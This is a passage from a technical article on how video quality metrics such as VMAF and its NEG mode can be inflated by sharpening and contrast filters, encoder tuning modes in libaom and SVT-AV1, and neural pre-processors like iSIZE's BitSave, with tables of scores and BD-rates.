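|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIF, finest scale | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.677 | 1.054 | 0.946 |
| VIF, second scale | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.940 | 1.079 | 0.964 |
| VIF, third scale | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 1.077 | 0.962 |
| VIF, coarsest scale | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.069 | 0.956 |
| DLM | 1.000 | 1.069 | 0.953 | 1.168 | 0.938 |
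| VMAF | 97.4 | 112.0 | 85.3 | 144.0 | 78.7 |

The original gets 97.4 in both modes. Equalisation pushes all five features above 1, but sharpening raises only DLM. Sharpening lowers all four VIF values, the finest by almost a quarter, presumably because the halos around edges don't fit a straight line and count as noise. The score still rises by more than 14 points. *Netflix Addresses VMAF Hackability with New Model*, Streaming Learning Center's report on the fix when it came out, says that VIF and DLM both over-respond to enhancement and that a repair has to deal with both. That's right for equalisation, but on this frame the whole sharpening bonus came through the one-degree rule.

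A DLM of 1.069 is only slightly above 1, but it raises the score a lot. The regression that turns features into scores was trained on compressed and rescaled clips, whose features would rarely have exceeded 1, so it has to extrapolate above that point, and evidently does so steeply.

NEG mode does more than cancel the bonus. Both filtered frames score well below the original, the equalised one by almost 19 points, and a cap at 1 can't cause that by itself. Part of the drop comes from whatever a filter does besides multiplying contrast, which VIF still counts as noise. Another part probably comes from the masking step in DLM, because the surplus contrast that no longer counts as restored detail now counts as impairment, which can hide detail. Li's third example, a plain linear contrast boost on the same frame, suggests this. Under the cap, the four VIF values stay between 0.98 and 1.00, while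 DLM falls to 0.957. With a uniform boost, the capped *R* should equal *O* almost everywhere, so the DLM ratio should be close to 1 unless masking lowers it.

So NEG mode scores a filtered frame as a damaged one, whether or not viewers would like it.

### Accuracy on compressed video, and the drop of 1 to 3 points

With the cap, VMAF matched viewers' ratings as well as before on the two rated sets mentioned earlier, Netflix's public clips and VQEG HD3. Li compared the rank correlation, the linear correlation and the typical prediction error, computing the last two after fitting an S-shaped curve between scores and ratings. He concluded that the change affects only the corner cases where a filter has been applied.

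The scores themselves did fall, however, typically by 1 to 3 points, on clips that nobody had enhanced, probably because the caps act locally. Even in a plain encode, some patches gain a little contrast, by accident or because of blocky edges, and the default model raises the score for it. A fairly even drop doesn't change the order of the clips, and the fitted curve compensates for it, so it would hardly have affected Li's three statistics.

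For most purposes the drop is harmless as long as nobody mixes the two modes. A service that targets a default score of 93 would use more bitrate than it needs if it required 93 in NEG mode. Nor can you conclude that an encoder with a default score of 95 is better than a rival with a NEG score of 93.

Netflix has a separate defence of the low scores that NEG mode gives to enhanced video. According to Fora Soft, a company that builds video software, Netflix calls NEG a conservative metric that helps to preserve creative intent. This defence concerns what a service owes to the people who made the film and doesn't predict how viewers would rate the enhanced video.

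### Reading the gap between the two scores

A tester can detect enhancement by scoring the same video with both models and subtracting one score from the other. Fora Soft does this in its codec comparisons and explains how to get both scores from a single run of FFmpeg. It treats a gap of a point or two as a sign of little enhancement, and a large gap as a reason not to trust the default score when comparing compression.

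The tester should first turn off the cap at 100 with the disable_clip option. On the newsreader frame, the gap is then 27 points for sharpening and 65 for equalisation. With the cap on, the gaps shrink to 15 and 21, which makes the two filters look much more alike than they are. It also helps to check the gap frame by frame, because a filter that an encoder applies only to some scenes may barely change the mean for a whole film.

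MSU's measurement tool can also print the individual features and draw maps of VIF and DLM, which show where in the picture a gain arises. A DLM value of 1.07 for a whole frame is hard to explain by ordinary compression.

PSNR and SSIM make a good cross-check because neither gives credit for extra contrast, and Netflix's software computes both in the same run. They can disagree badly, however. For the linear contrast boost on the newsreader frame, Li prints these results:

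| Metric | Score |
|---|---|
| Default VMAF (capped) | 100 |
| VMAF, NEG mode | 88.0 |
| PSNR | 24.4 dB |
| SSIM | 0.987 |

A PSNR of 24.4 dB means a typical error of about 15 brightness levels per pixel, which would be severe damage if it came from compression. The SSIM value, however, is close to that of a perfect copy. PSNR counts every change in brightness, including one that leaves all the detail intact. SSIM's contrast term is roughly 2*k*/(1 + *k*²) when contrast is multiplied by *k*, so a 10% boost lowers it by less than half a percent. A tester who reported only SSIM would have missed this filter, and the MSU group's 2019 search found settings that barely changed SSIM on some videos.

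A large gap between the default and NEG scores shows that a good part of the default score comes from places where the processed picture has more contrast than the original. It doesn't show who added the contrast or why, since the filter might be part of the encoder or a separate step that the service added on purpose. It also doesn't show that the picture looks worse. MSU's viewers ranked a tone-mapped version above the original, and that tone mapping would presumably have produced a large gap. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* reports that Netflix recommends NEG mode for evaluating codecs and the default model for judging compression and enhancement together.

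Small gaps between the VMAF and no-enhancement-gain scores are harder to interpret because the usual drop is 1 to 3 points, so a filter that adds 2 points can go unnoticed. Comparing the gap with that of a plain encoder on the same clip at a similar bitrate helps a little, but one kind of filter leaves no gap at all.

### Filters that NEG mode still credits

The caps apply only to gains above 1, and the gain in compressed video is mostly below that. A filter can therefore raise the gain of a blurred patch back up to 1 and increase the score by the same amount in both modes.

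Take the earlier patch again, with a variance of 10 and visual noise of 2, and suppose that compression has left it with a gain of 0.8 and coding noise of 1. A filter applied after decoding multiplies the contrast by *k*. It amplifies the coding noise too, since it can't tell noise from picture. The VIF formula then gives, for this one patch:

| Contrast multiplied by | Resulting gain *g* | Default VIF | VIF with the cap |
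|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no filter) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

In the default column, the score always rises with contrast. With the cap, the score peaks when the filter restores the original contrast exactly, and a stronger filter scores lower because the amplified noise still counts. Tuning a filter for NEG mode therefore produces a milder filter than tuning for default VMAF. At *k* = 1.25, the filter raises the score in both modes, and the two scores are equal.

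Whether that counts as gaming depends on the picture, since undoing blur can improve it. But the patch also has more coding noise than before, and viewers may not weigh lost contrast against added noise the way the formula does.

The MSU group tested NEG mode on compressed video in 2021, in the same study that tuned CLAHE and other filters for default VMAF. Gamma correction combined with unsharp masking worked best. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* reports that the combination raised NEG scores by up to 23.6%, by 5.93% on average, and by more than 5% in 15 of 22 videos. (The group's "percent" most likely means points, as with its other results on compressed video.) If the average covers the same 22 videos, the gain still averages about 5 without the video that gained most, so the result doesn't depend on one outlier.

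These gains are far smaller than those for default VMAF, where CLAHE's gain averaged 63%, although that figure isn't strictly comparable because it comes from uncompressed video. They are still large enough to decide a codec comparison. In the earlier invented BD-rate example, where gaining ten points required doubling the bitrate, an extra 5.9 points would look like a bitrate saving of about 34%. As with default VMAF, though, the researchers tuned the settings to each video.

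The researchers did not show the NEG-tuned clips to viewers. In the viewer test for default VMAF, people ranked the same combination of filters last, but those versions had settings chosen for a different target, and the arithmetic above suggests that the NEG-tuned ones would be milder. The study therefore shows that a filter can move NEG scores by several points, but not how much of that movement was unmatched by a change in picture quality. The researchers' advice not to rely on either version of VMAF alone in a benchmark still holds.

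In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) treat fine-tuning a neural image codec on NEG as an attack, and find that NEG is still vulnerable to it. They propose a training objective that includes NEG in a more robust form, for tuning either the encoder or the decoder. A network can change an image in far more ways than a gamma curve and an unsharp mask can, so it is unsurprising that fine-tuning exposes weaknesses the caps don't cover.

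Engineers still use NEG mode because it blocks the easiest way to raise a score. *Evolution of NVENC Efficiency* (2026), a comparison of several generations of Nvidia's hardware encoder, reports BD-rates at equal NEG scores for 4K video. Netflix uses NEG in developing AV2, according to Fora Soft.

### VMAF v1

With the v1 models of June 2026, Netflix made the cap standard. Fora Soft, citing Netflix's announcement, reports that v1 has the enhancement gain limit on by default and needs no separate NEG model. Fora Soft's *VMAF explained* lists the other changes, several of which bear on filters:

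- v1 drops VIF, which was the most expensive feature to compute.
- It adds an additive-impairment feature (AIM) and combines it with DLM, so that blockiness and other clutter cost more than a slightly soft picture.
- It adds CAMBI, Netflix's detector for banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in a smooth sky.
- It measures damage to colour, which v0 ignored completely.
- It builds the viewing distance into DLM's sensitivity weighting, where v0 converted the finished score for phones.

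Removing VIF eliminates one of the two ways contrast raised the score, leaving the cap on DLM to limit the other. AIM may matter more. In v0, the program computed the impairment *A* for every coefficient but never gave it to the regression as a separate feature. If v1 defines impairment as Li's memo does, whatever the cap cuts from the restored part goes into *A*, and oversharpening should now lower the score directly. CAMBI could also penalise strong equalisation, because stretching a narrow range of brightness across a wide one leaves steps in smooth areas. The design makes both effects plausible, but they would have to be measured.

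No independent test of v1 against sharpening and contrast filters seems to have been published. The table above shows that restoring contrast up to the original level still earns credit. That weakness comes from the cap at 1 rather than from VIF itself, so v1 could well have inherited it through DLM. Netflix invites feedback on v1 in its repository and says the models will continue to change.

Researchers have begun to use v1 scores in place of viewers' ratings. *JEVQA* (2026), a study on predicting video quality from an encoded file's data and pixels, treated v1 scores as the true quality in one experiment, which used 1,936 encodes made from 22 source clips with four encoders. The experiment compressed and rescaled the clips but applied no enhancement filters, so it doesn't show how v1 handles them. A predictor trained on v1 scores would also learn any errors in them.

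Older scores will stay in circulation for some time. Fora Soft notes that FFmpeg's VMAF filter still uses v0.6.1 when the user names no model, and that version rewards contrast. Scores from v0 and v1 are not comparable. A score above 100 is no longer always a warning sign, because v1's model for 4K televisions viewed from three screen heights away has a scale that runs to 110. The gain limit is already on in v1, but a tester who wants to see how much it changes a score can still run the two v0 models side by side.

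## Encoders that sharpen the picture before compressing it

A developer can also build the sharpening filter into the encoder. Google's engineers did this in 2020 for libaom, the AV1 encoder of the Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia). The developers of SVT-AV1, a second open-source AV1 encoder, followed in July 2026. In both programs, the user turns the filter on by setting the encoder to tune for VMAF. Encoders had tuning options before VMAF existed, but those options didn't change the picture before compressing it.

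### Tuning for PSNR and SSIM

Encoders such as x264 and x265 normally allow some errors that lower PSNR but don't bother viewers. For instance, they may keep a texture looking lively even if it matches the original less well pixel by pixel. Streaming Learning Center's *SVT-AV1 and Libaom Tune for PSNR by Default* (2022) quotes x265's documentation on the psnr and ssim options, which turn off every optimisation that lowers the metric score to improve perceived quality. The x265 developers recommend these options for benchmarking with PSNR or SSIM. A tester who uses them gets a higher score, but viewers should like the picture slightly less.

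In his article, Jan Ozer found that libaom and SVT-AV1 both tuned for PSNR by default. He had expected a default aimed at viewers, as in most other encoders. Two years earlier, the same default had surprised an FFmpeg developer, Hoyos (2020). When Wang Cao, a contributor, proposed giving FFmpeg users access to libaom's tuning option, Hoyos asked in *Add a libaom command-line opton 'tune'* whether libaom was "only made to please automatic comparison tests". Cao agreed that the default should reflect how people see video.

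These options can change the result of a comparison even when the tester measures VMAF. Ozer writes that tuning can shift a VMAF score by up to 3 points. For x264 and x265, which have no option to tune for VMAF, Streaming Learning Center's *Tuning for Metrics* suggests tuning for PSNR.

### How libaom chooses a sharpening strength

Libaom's tune=vmaf puts an unsharp mask in front of the encoder and also changes how the encoder spends its bits. AOMedia's *tune vmaf* (2019), the source file for the mode, which the developers kept revising after that date, contains the same sharpening formula that the MSU group used. The encoder still has to choose the amount for each frame, and it does so by trial:

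1. It makes a slightly blurred copy of the frame.
2. It sharpens the frame by some amount and computes the VMAF score of the result against the original. It has not compressed anything yet.
3. It works out the value of that amount as (variance of the original / variance of the sharpened frame) × (VMAF − 97.43).
4. It raises the amount by 0.05 and tries again, stopping when the value no longer rises, after 20 steps, or at an amount of about 1.

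An unmodified frame scores 97.43 against itself. The variance measures how much brightness varies within 64×64-pixel blocks. Sharpening increases it, and busier blocks usually take more bits, so the ratio is presumably a proxy for the extra bitrate. In a hypothetical example, an amount of 0.50 adds 10 points and raises the variance by 10%, for a value of 10/1.10 = 9.1. An amount of 0.55 adds 10.3 points and raises the variance by 15%, for a value of 9.0, so the encoder chooses 0.50. For later frames, it starts from the amount it chose for a comparable earlier frame and searches up or down. The code can also refine the amount for each block separately, up to 1.5.

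These are strong settings. The MSU group needed an amount of only 0.18 to gain almost four points on its bay video.

The search takes place before compression, so the filter has no encoder blur to undo. The frame starts with the features of a perfect copy, and the filter can raise the score only by pushing them past that level. The search therefore optimizes for exactly the increase in score that NEG mode removes.

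The usual cap of 100 on VMAF scores limited what preprocessing could add, because it left less than three points to gain. An early version of AOMedia's code kept this cap, but the AOMedia change log lists a later revision titled "Improve VMAF preprocessing by disabling VMAF score clip".

### How the mode changes rate-distortion decisions

For every block of the picture, an encoder chooses among many ways of coding it. It picks the one with the lowest cost

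*J* = *D* + λ*R*

where *D* is the distortion, *R* the number of bits, and λ the price of a bit. With a high λ the encoder saves bits, and with a low λ it protects quality. Engineers call this rate-distortion optimisation. *VMAF And Variants* (2021) estimates that a modern encoder may make millions of such decisions per second on 4K or 8K video, typically with squared error as *D*. No encoder could run VMAF that often, and VMAF scores whole frames anyway.

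According to the survey *Video Quality Assessment* (2024), researchers who optimise for perceived quality have generally replaced the distortion term *D* with VMAF or SSIM. Libaom does this indirectly, by keeping squared error as the distortion and changing λ from block to block. Sai Deng, who wrote much of the mode's code, also co-wrote the conference paper *VMAF Based Rate-Distortion Optimization for Video Coding* (Deng, Han and Xu, 2020).

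To find out how much each block matters to VMAF, the encoder shrinks the frame to half size and blurs one block at a time. It then divides the squared error that the blur causes by the drop in the whole frame's VMAF. With *w* for that ratio, the encoder multiplies λ by

6 · (1 − e<sup>−0.05*w*</sup>) + 0.8

If a small error lowers VMAF a lot, *w* is close to 0, the factor is close to 0.8, and the block gets more bits. At *w* = 10 the factor is about 3.2. Where the blur hardly changes VMAF, the factor approaches 6.8 and the encoder uses fewer bits.

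The mode also uses VMAF's motion feature. According to a comment in the code, VMAF gives the same pair of original and damaged frames a higher score when there is more motion. On frames with a lot of motion, the encoder therefore uses a coarser quantiser, which rounds the picture data more roughly and so gives smaller files but more damage. The developers later limited this adjustment to fix a "VQ issue" described in another comment, where VQ presumably means visual quality. If so, tuning for the score without that limit had visibly harmed the picture in at least one case.

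### How much bitrate the mode saves

In *Add support for passing tune parameter to aomenc*, an FFmpeg user, 0bugs, asked for access to the option because it "provides considerable bitrate reductions (37%)". 0bugs didn't explain how the figure was measured. It is probably a saving at equal VMAF, in which case the option doesn't by itself make files 37% smaller.

The reduction then appears only if someone lowers the bitrate until the sharpened video's score falls to that of the unsharpened one. This adds compression damage, so whether the video looks better to viewers depends on how much they like the sharpening.

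A method that changes only the encoder's block decisions saved far less. *VMAF Oriented Perceptual Coding Based on Piecewise Metric Coupling* relates VMAF to squared error around a given level of damage and uses that relationship to guide those decisions. It reports savings of 3.61% and 2.67%, but the BD-rate calculation can introduce errors at least that large when comparing encoders by VMAF. The method differs from libaom's, so its results can't be used to work out how much of the 37% comes from the filter.

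### Li's check on one frame

For the memo that introduced NEG, Li used libaom to compress the first frame of the newsreader clip with and without tune=vmaf, then scored both results with the cap at 100 turned off.

| Encode | Default VMAF | NEG mode | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| tune=vmaf | 104.8 | 87.7 | 17.1 |
| No VMAF tuning | 95.1 | 93.4 | 1.7 |

The tuned encode scores almost 10 points higher than the plain one in default VMAF but almost 6 points lower in NEG mode. The plain encode's default and NEG scores differ only by the small amount seen in any unenhanced video, while the tuned encode's differ by ten times as much. The feature values Li prints suggest the same cause as on his sharpened frame. With tuning, the detail-loss metric rises from 0.993 to 1.038, while VIF at the finest scale falls from 0.798 to 0.705.

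Li used the same quality setting for both encodes, which doesn't guarantee the same bitrate, and he gives no file sizes. The mode could have made the file larger, since a sharpened frame contains more detail and usually takes more bits, or smaller, since the changes to λ can save bits. If the tuned file was larger, its lead by default VMAF would shrink at equal bitrate and its deficit in NEG mode would grow. If it was smaller, some of the NEG deficit comes from having fewer bits.

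Enhancement before compression can greatly increase the bitrate. *SCENE* (2026), a paper on a neural network that enhances video before encoding, reports gains of up to 10.6 VMAF points with AV1. The bitrate rose so much that the enhanced and plain versions had no VMAF range in common, so the researchers could not compute a BD-rate. Enhancement probably made the file larger for Li's frame too, though libaom's filter is different from the network in *SCENE*.

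Li's check is strong evidence about where the tuned encode's points come from, at least on this frame, but it doesn't show that the picture looks worse.

### Tuning for NEG

After Netflix released NEG, libaom's developers added a mode called tune=vmaf_neg, which still sharpens the video. The original search for how much to sharpen would not have worked in this mode, because sharpening an uncompressed frame lowers its NEG score. Instead, the encoder takes the decoded picture of a frame it has already compressed, finds the amount of sharpening that brings that picture's NEG score closest to the maximum, and applies that amount to a later frame before compressing it.

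*Add tune=vmaf_neg mode*, the note that accompanied AOMedia's new code, includes a table of results for four sets of test clips. The table has no units, but the numbers look like BD-rates in percent, where a negative value means a lower bitrate for the same score.

| Test clips | PSNR | SSIM | Default VMAF | NEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, 10-bit | +12.8 | +5.4 | −20.3 | −8.2 |
| Medium resolution, 10-bit | +11.5 | +6.2 | −21.0 | −7.7 |
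| Medium resolution | +12.1 | +8.1 | −16.7 | −6.1 |
| High definition | +11.0 | +7.4 | −20.2 | −7.8 |

On this reading, the mode saves 6 to 8% of the bitrate at equal NEG but needs 11 to 13% more at equal PSNR. NEG rewards filters that restore contrast up to the original's level, and this mode benefits by applying such a filter inside the encoder. Some of the saving must also come from the changes to λ and the quantiser, which this mode shares with tune=vmaf. The developers attribute a 1.8% saving at equal NEG to adapting the filter strength instead of fixing it.

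The 6 to 8% may reflect a real improvement, because compression softens a picture and a little sharpening beforehand can leave the decoded version with about the right contrast. However, the result scores lower on PSNR and SSIM, which both measure fidelity to the original, and the developers mention no viewer test that could show which metrics are right.

### SVT-AV1's TUNE-VMAF

Running VMAF again and again on every frame is slow. The developers of SVT-AV1, a faster encoder than libaom, found a way to sharpen for VMAF without running it during encoding at all. Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner, in *Add and optimize TUNE-VMAF mode*, describe the steps:

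- The encoder applies an unsharp mask to the luma, the brightness part of the picture, and leaves the colours alone. It makes the blurred copy by averaging neighbouring pixels several times over, which is cheap to compute.
- It derives one strength from the quantiser and another from the amount of texture in the frame, and uses the smaller of the two. A frame gets strong sharpening only if both call for it.
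- It estimates the noise in the frame and sharpens noisy frames less. A sharpening filter amplifies noise, and noise takes many bits to compress.
- It limits the detail signal, the difference between the frame and its blurred copy, before multiplying it by the strength. The limit depends on the quantiser.
- It adjusts the quantiser for the colour channels, to keep brightness and colour in balance after a filter that changes only brightness.

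The fourth step is meant to protect PSNR. In the earlier unsharp mask example, the difference at the edge was 16.7 on either side, and the gap between the two middle pixels grew from 50 to about 83. If the difference were limited to 8, an invented figure, the gap would grow only to 66, and the squared error at each of the two pixels would fall from about 278 to 64. The limit would change nothing on a smooth surface, where the difference is already below it.

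So the developers have replaced libaom's search with fixed rules, which makes the mode practical for everyday encoding. It also means an encoder can be optimized for a metric without containing it, so a tester would not find VMAF in the program's running code.

AOMedia's 14 July release notes, *SVT-AV1 v4.2.0* (2026), describe the mode as "targeting ~15% VMAF BD-rate improvement at minimal PSNR loss". The notes give this figure only as a target and don't name the VMAF model behind it. Khalilkhemakhem and PDX-Runner plotted their results for El Fuente, a set of test footage, but the text of their description doesn't name a model either, or mention NEG scores or a viewer test.

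The significance of the 15% depends on which VMAF model the developers used. If they used v0.6.1, the 15% includes full credit for added sharpness. Libaom's NEG-tuned mode gives a rough idea of how much might remain without that credit. Its savings at equal NEG were 37 to 40% of its savings at equal default VMAF, and the same proportion would reduce 15% to about 6%. The real figure could well be lower, because SVT-AV1's filter works differently and, as far as the description shows, nobody tuned it for NEG. If the developers used NEG or the new v1 model, both of which limit the credit, 15% would be much more impressive.

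Users can test this by encoding some clips at several bitrates, with and without the `--tune 5` option, and computing the BD-rate with both v0 models.

The low PSNR loss suggests that the filter is gentle, so viewers are unlikely to object to it. But they may not notice it either, in which case cutting the bitrate by 15% would leave them with a slightly worse picture.

### Tune IQ, a mode tested on viewers

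AOMedia also maintains libavif, software for the still-image format AVIF, which uses AV1 compression. Since version 1.4.0, released in March 2026, libavif has used a tuning mode called tune IQ (image quality) by default. AOMedia's *Libavif v1.4.0 Boasts Major Updates to Encoder Technology* reports that the libavif team ran several rounds of evaluation and subjective testing to guide the mode's development. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or votes, so readers can't tell how clearly people preferred the new mode.

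Many of the ideas come from SVT-AV1-PSY, a fork of SVT-AV1 that volunteers started in January 2024. Barba and Rosato explain in *SVTAV1PSY* that the volunteers were unhappy with the state of AV1 encoders. In their view, developers had shifted their focus from how video looks to how it scores, and both libaom and SVT-AV1 had become "benchmaxxed". They describe SVT-AV1 as optimized for the average of PSNR, SSIM and VMAF.

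Even so, the developers relied heavily on metrics. For still images they used SSIMULACRA 2 and Butteraugli, two full-reference metrics, and optimised every feature around one set of test images. For example, AV1 has 15 predefined quantisation matrices, which set how coarsely the encoder rounds large shapes and fine detail. The developers plotted quality against file size for each matrix and used the best matrix in each part of the range. Afterwards they checked the results on other image sets, with another metric and by eye.

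Tune IQ is partly tuned for metrics, since AOMedia lists better scores on specific metrics as one of its goals, alongside better quality for people. But the methods the developers describe all concern how the encoder allocates bits and uses AV1's tools. None of them sharpens the image before compression, so it is fair to credit the gain to the encoder. Some of that gain could still come from a quirk of SSIMULACRA 2, and viewer tests are the way to detect that.

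### Using the options, and comparing encoders fairly

A streaming service may have good reasons to use a sharpening mode. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance write that fine detail is crucial for clarity and realism but takes a lot of bitrate to encode, and they built a system that picks the type and strength of filter for each video. Li, whose check exposed the effect of tune=vmaf, writes that his team highly respects Google's effort. The Debian manual page for libaom's command-line program also lists vmaf_with_preprocessing and vmaf_without_preprocessing as separate options, and anyone can read the code. Users of a proprietary encoder with a hidden filter would have no such documentation or code to check.

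A score from such a mode can mislead readers of a codec comparison, who see an encoder's name and a percentage and assume that the percentage measures compression. In 2019, before tune=vmaf existed, Zvezdakova and colleagues warned that competitors could cheat in comparisons by tuning their codecs for VMAF. With an open and documented option, a tester can produce the same misleading result without anyone cheating.

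The filter can also distort a comparison in the other direction. *Deep Perceptual Preprocessing* (Chadha, 2021), the supplement to a paper on a neural pre-processor, lists vmaf_with_preprocessing as the setting for the study's AV1 encodes, for both the default VMAF and the NEG scores. That setting favors AV1 on default VMAF, but it may have put AV1 at a disadvantage on NEG, if it lowers NEG scores as tune=vmaf did on Li's frame.

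The old advice to tune encoders for the metric being measured does not suit VMAF. Tuning for PSNR turned off every encoder's perceptual optimizations, but tuning for VMAF turns on a filter in libaom and SVT-AV1, and x264 and x265 have no such option. Ozer's rule for comparisons is to treat all codecs alike, which for VMAF means either leaving the filters off or applying the same filter before every encoder.

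Test reports also need to state which VMAF model was used. Netflix's software, which AOMedia's common test conditions call for, includes default VMAF, NEG and v1, so a reader can't tell from "measured with VMAF" whether sharpening counted toward the score. A tester using NEG would have caught the tuned encode on Li's frame, but one who compared a plain encoder with libaom's tune=vmaf_neg would still credit some of the filter's gain to compression. The vmaf_without_preprocessing setting avoids this because it keeps the changes to bit allocation and leaves out the filter.

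## Neural networks that prepare video for compression and are credited with bitrate savings

A learned pre-processor is a neural network that alters each frame before an ordinary encoder compresses it. The network learns these changes from examples, whereas the filters in libaom and SVT-AV1 apply one formula at varying strength. Neither the encoder nor viewers' devices need to change, so a streaming service can add such a network fairly easily. Developers have claimed bitrate savings of 10 to 60%, based mostly on metric scores.

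### How the network learns

Training needs a gradient, and a real encoder doesn't supply one because it rounds its numbers. If it rounds to multiples of 10, then 22 and 23 both become 20. A small change to the input doesn't change the output, so the training program has no direction in which to adjust the network. Developers therefore train with an imitation encoder that replaces such steps with smooth ones, for instance by adding a little random noise instead of rounding.

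*A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression* (2025) describes a typical imitation of an encoder, used to train a network that prepares video for recognition software rather than for people. The imitation predicts each frame from the previous frame or from other parts of the same frame, compresses the prediction error, and rebuilds the picture. A statistical model estimates how many bits this would take. After training, a real encoder replaces the imitation.

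The network learns to minimise a sum of penalties, in outline:

loss = fidelity + γ · perceptual + λ · rate

The fidelity term grows as the picture departs from the original, the perceptual term grows as a quality metric's score falls, and the rate term grows with the estimated number of bits. The weights γ and λ set the balance. With a high λ, the network removes detail that takes many bits to encode. With a high γ, it makes changes that raise the metric's score, whether or not viewers like them.

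### Deep Perceptual Preprocessing

The best-documented example comes from iSIZE, a London company. In *Deep Perceptual Preprocessing for Video Coding*, Chadha and Andreopoulos (2021) describe a convolutional network that processes each frame once. Its training loss includes a fidelity term, which combines the average pixel difference with SSIM, and a perceptual term, which comes from a trained no-reference metric. They report an average bitrate saving of 11% with H.264, AV1 and VVC, the successor to HEVC.

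*Supplementary Material for Deep Perceptual Preprocessing for Video Coding* breaks that figure down. The test set has 16 clips from the Xiph collection and 24 from the Consumer Digital Video Library, all in 1080p. (Four of the library's clips appear twice, with nearly identical results, so there are really 36.) The researchers encoded each clip at eight resolutions, enlarged the results to 1080p, and computed BD-rates against the same encoder without the network:

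| Encoder | SSIM | NEG | Default VMAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264, slowest preset tested | −2.8% | −11.4% | −19.3% |
| AV1, tuned for SSIM | −2.5% | −11.1% | −23.0% |
| AV1, with libaom's own sharpening | −1.6% | −8.1% | −20.3% |
| VVC | −3.4% | −4.8% | −18.0% |

The mean saving across the three metrics is between 8.7 and 12.2% for every encoder setting, so the headline 11% is evidently an average of this kind. That average is hard to interpret because two of the three metrics are versions of VMAF, and the largest saving comes from the version that rewards added contrast. The saving is about 3% by SSIM alone.

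The source of the gain varies between example frames in the supplement. With AV1 at 1,070 kilobits per second, the network raised the default score of a clip called "park joy" by 3.7 points and its NEG score by 2.4, so most of the gain remained under the cap on contrast. On the football clip "touchdown pass", the default score rose by 5.7 points but the NEG score by only 0.8.

Chadha and Andreopoulos also tried different values for the weights λ and γ. On "sunflower", a nearly static clip, a high λ raised VMAF but lowered SSIM, and they considered the result too far from the source. Raising γ also increased VMAF, but too high a value lowered SSIM at the higher bitrates. They took the rise in VMAF as a sign that the picture might look better, but VMAF cannot establish that for enhanced video.

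The comparison also gave the network a slight advantage. For each clip, the researchers pooled encodes from several networks trained with different values of λ and drew the curve through the best points. The plain encoder's curve came from only one version of the source. A service could choose among several networks in the same way, but it would have to make several times as many encodes.

Chadha and Andreopoulos reported NEG when it was less than a year old, which was good practice. The NEG savings make it unlikely that the network only adds contrast, but they don't prove that the picture improved, because filters can raise NEG too. The SSIM saving is weaker evidence than it looks, because SSIM was part of the training loss. The paper gives no viewer ratings alongside these figures.

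### Ozer's control for BitSave

iSIZE sold a pre-processor called BitSave. 8K Association's *Pre Encoding 8K with iSIZE BitSave* refers readers to the 2021 paper for the method and quotes the company's chief executive, Sergio Grce, on its "fidelity, perceptual, and rate loss functions". The company's website claimed a 40 to 60% reduction in bitrate.

Jan Ozer tested the lower end of that claim for Streaming Media. He encoded 17 clips of animation, games, sport and film with x264 in three versions:

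- the untouched source, at a bitrate that gave a VMAF score of about 93 to 95;
- the source with his mild FFmpeg contrast and sharpening filters, at the same bitrate;
- the BitSave output, at 60% of that bitrate.

The filtered version narrowly had the highest average VMAF score but the lowest PSNR and SSIM. The untouched version scored highest on both PSNR and SSIM, and BitSave fell in between. iSIZE said such drops occur because a pre-processor alters the encoder's input to suit human perception.

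Ozer compared frames by eye and concluded that BitSave had not delivered the promised 40% saving, at least against his filters and possibly against the untouched video. Some game footage looked much worse, and iSIZE acknowledged that its models needed work on that kind of content.

The filtered version used two thirds more bits than the BitSave version, so its narrow win doesn't show that BitSave is merely a filter. In a smaller test with 11 five-second clips, all at 1.75 megabits per second, BitSave beat the filters on VMAF, PSNR and SSIM, and Ozer thought it looked clearly better. He called BitSave a legitimate technology that also benefits from VMAF's weakness, because it raises the contrast of most videos.

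The two free filters serve as a control. Comparing BitSave only with untouched video would show that VMAF rises, but the filters also raise it, with no model of human vision and no information about the encoder. If a product can't beat them at the same bitrate, its VMAF gain is no evidence that it does anything a line of FFmpeg options can't. Its video might still look better, but its maker would need other evidence to show that.

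Beating the two filters is weaker evidence than losing to them, because a network can alter a picture in many more ways and so may also be better at exploiting VMAF. The comparison also needs reasonably well-tuned filters and scores with room to rise. In the 17-clip test, the untouched versions already scored 93 to 95, so with the usual cap at 100, no version could have gained more than about 7 points.

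iSIZE objected to the comparison. Its claim, the company told Streaming Media, referred to the same encoding recipe without any additional perceptual pre-processing, such as Ozer's filters. That is a fair reading of what the 40% was measured against. But a service deciding whether to pay for BitSave will want to know how it compares with a free alternative, and Ozer had in any case included the unfiltered version.

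### Networks trained only to raise a score

In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics* (2022), Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin of Moscow State University trained small networks to raise one metric each on JPEG images. Their loss used only the perceptual term, with no separate term for fidelity or rate. The metrics were LPIPS, DISTS, VIF (the measure of visual information used in VMAF) and HaarPSI (a hand-designed metric that compares local structure using wavelets).

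Each network has only 32,707 adjustable weights. The researchers trained on 11,000 images through DiffJPEG, a differentiable imitation of JPEG, and tested on 1,500 others. When they repeated the measurement with real JPEG software, the gains were smaller but did not disappear. In the viewer test, 531 people chose the better image from pairs of JPEG-compressed images, only one of which had first gone through the network.

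| Metric | Largest gain | Average gain, real JPEG at quality 10 | Pairs in which the metric favoured the processed image | Choices in which people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTS | 34.5% | 6.3% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| LPIPS | 36.8% | 18.9% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 98.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| HaarPSI | 22.6% | 2.0% | 57.5% | 17.9% |

(A gain here always means a better score, though LPIPS and DISTS count downwards.)

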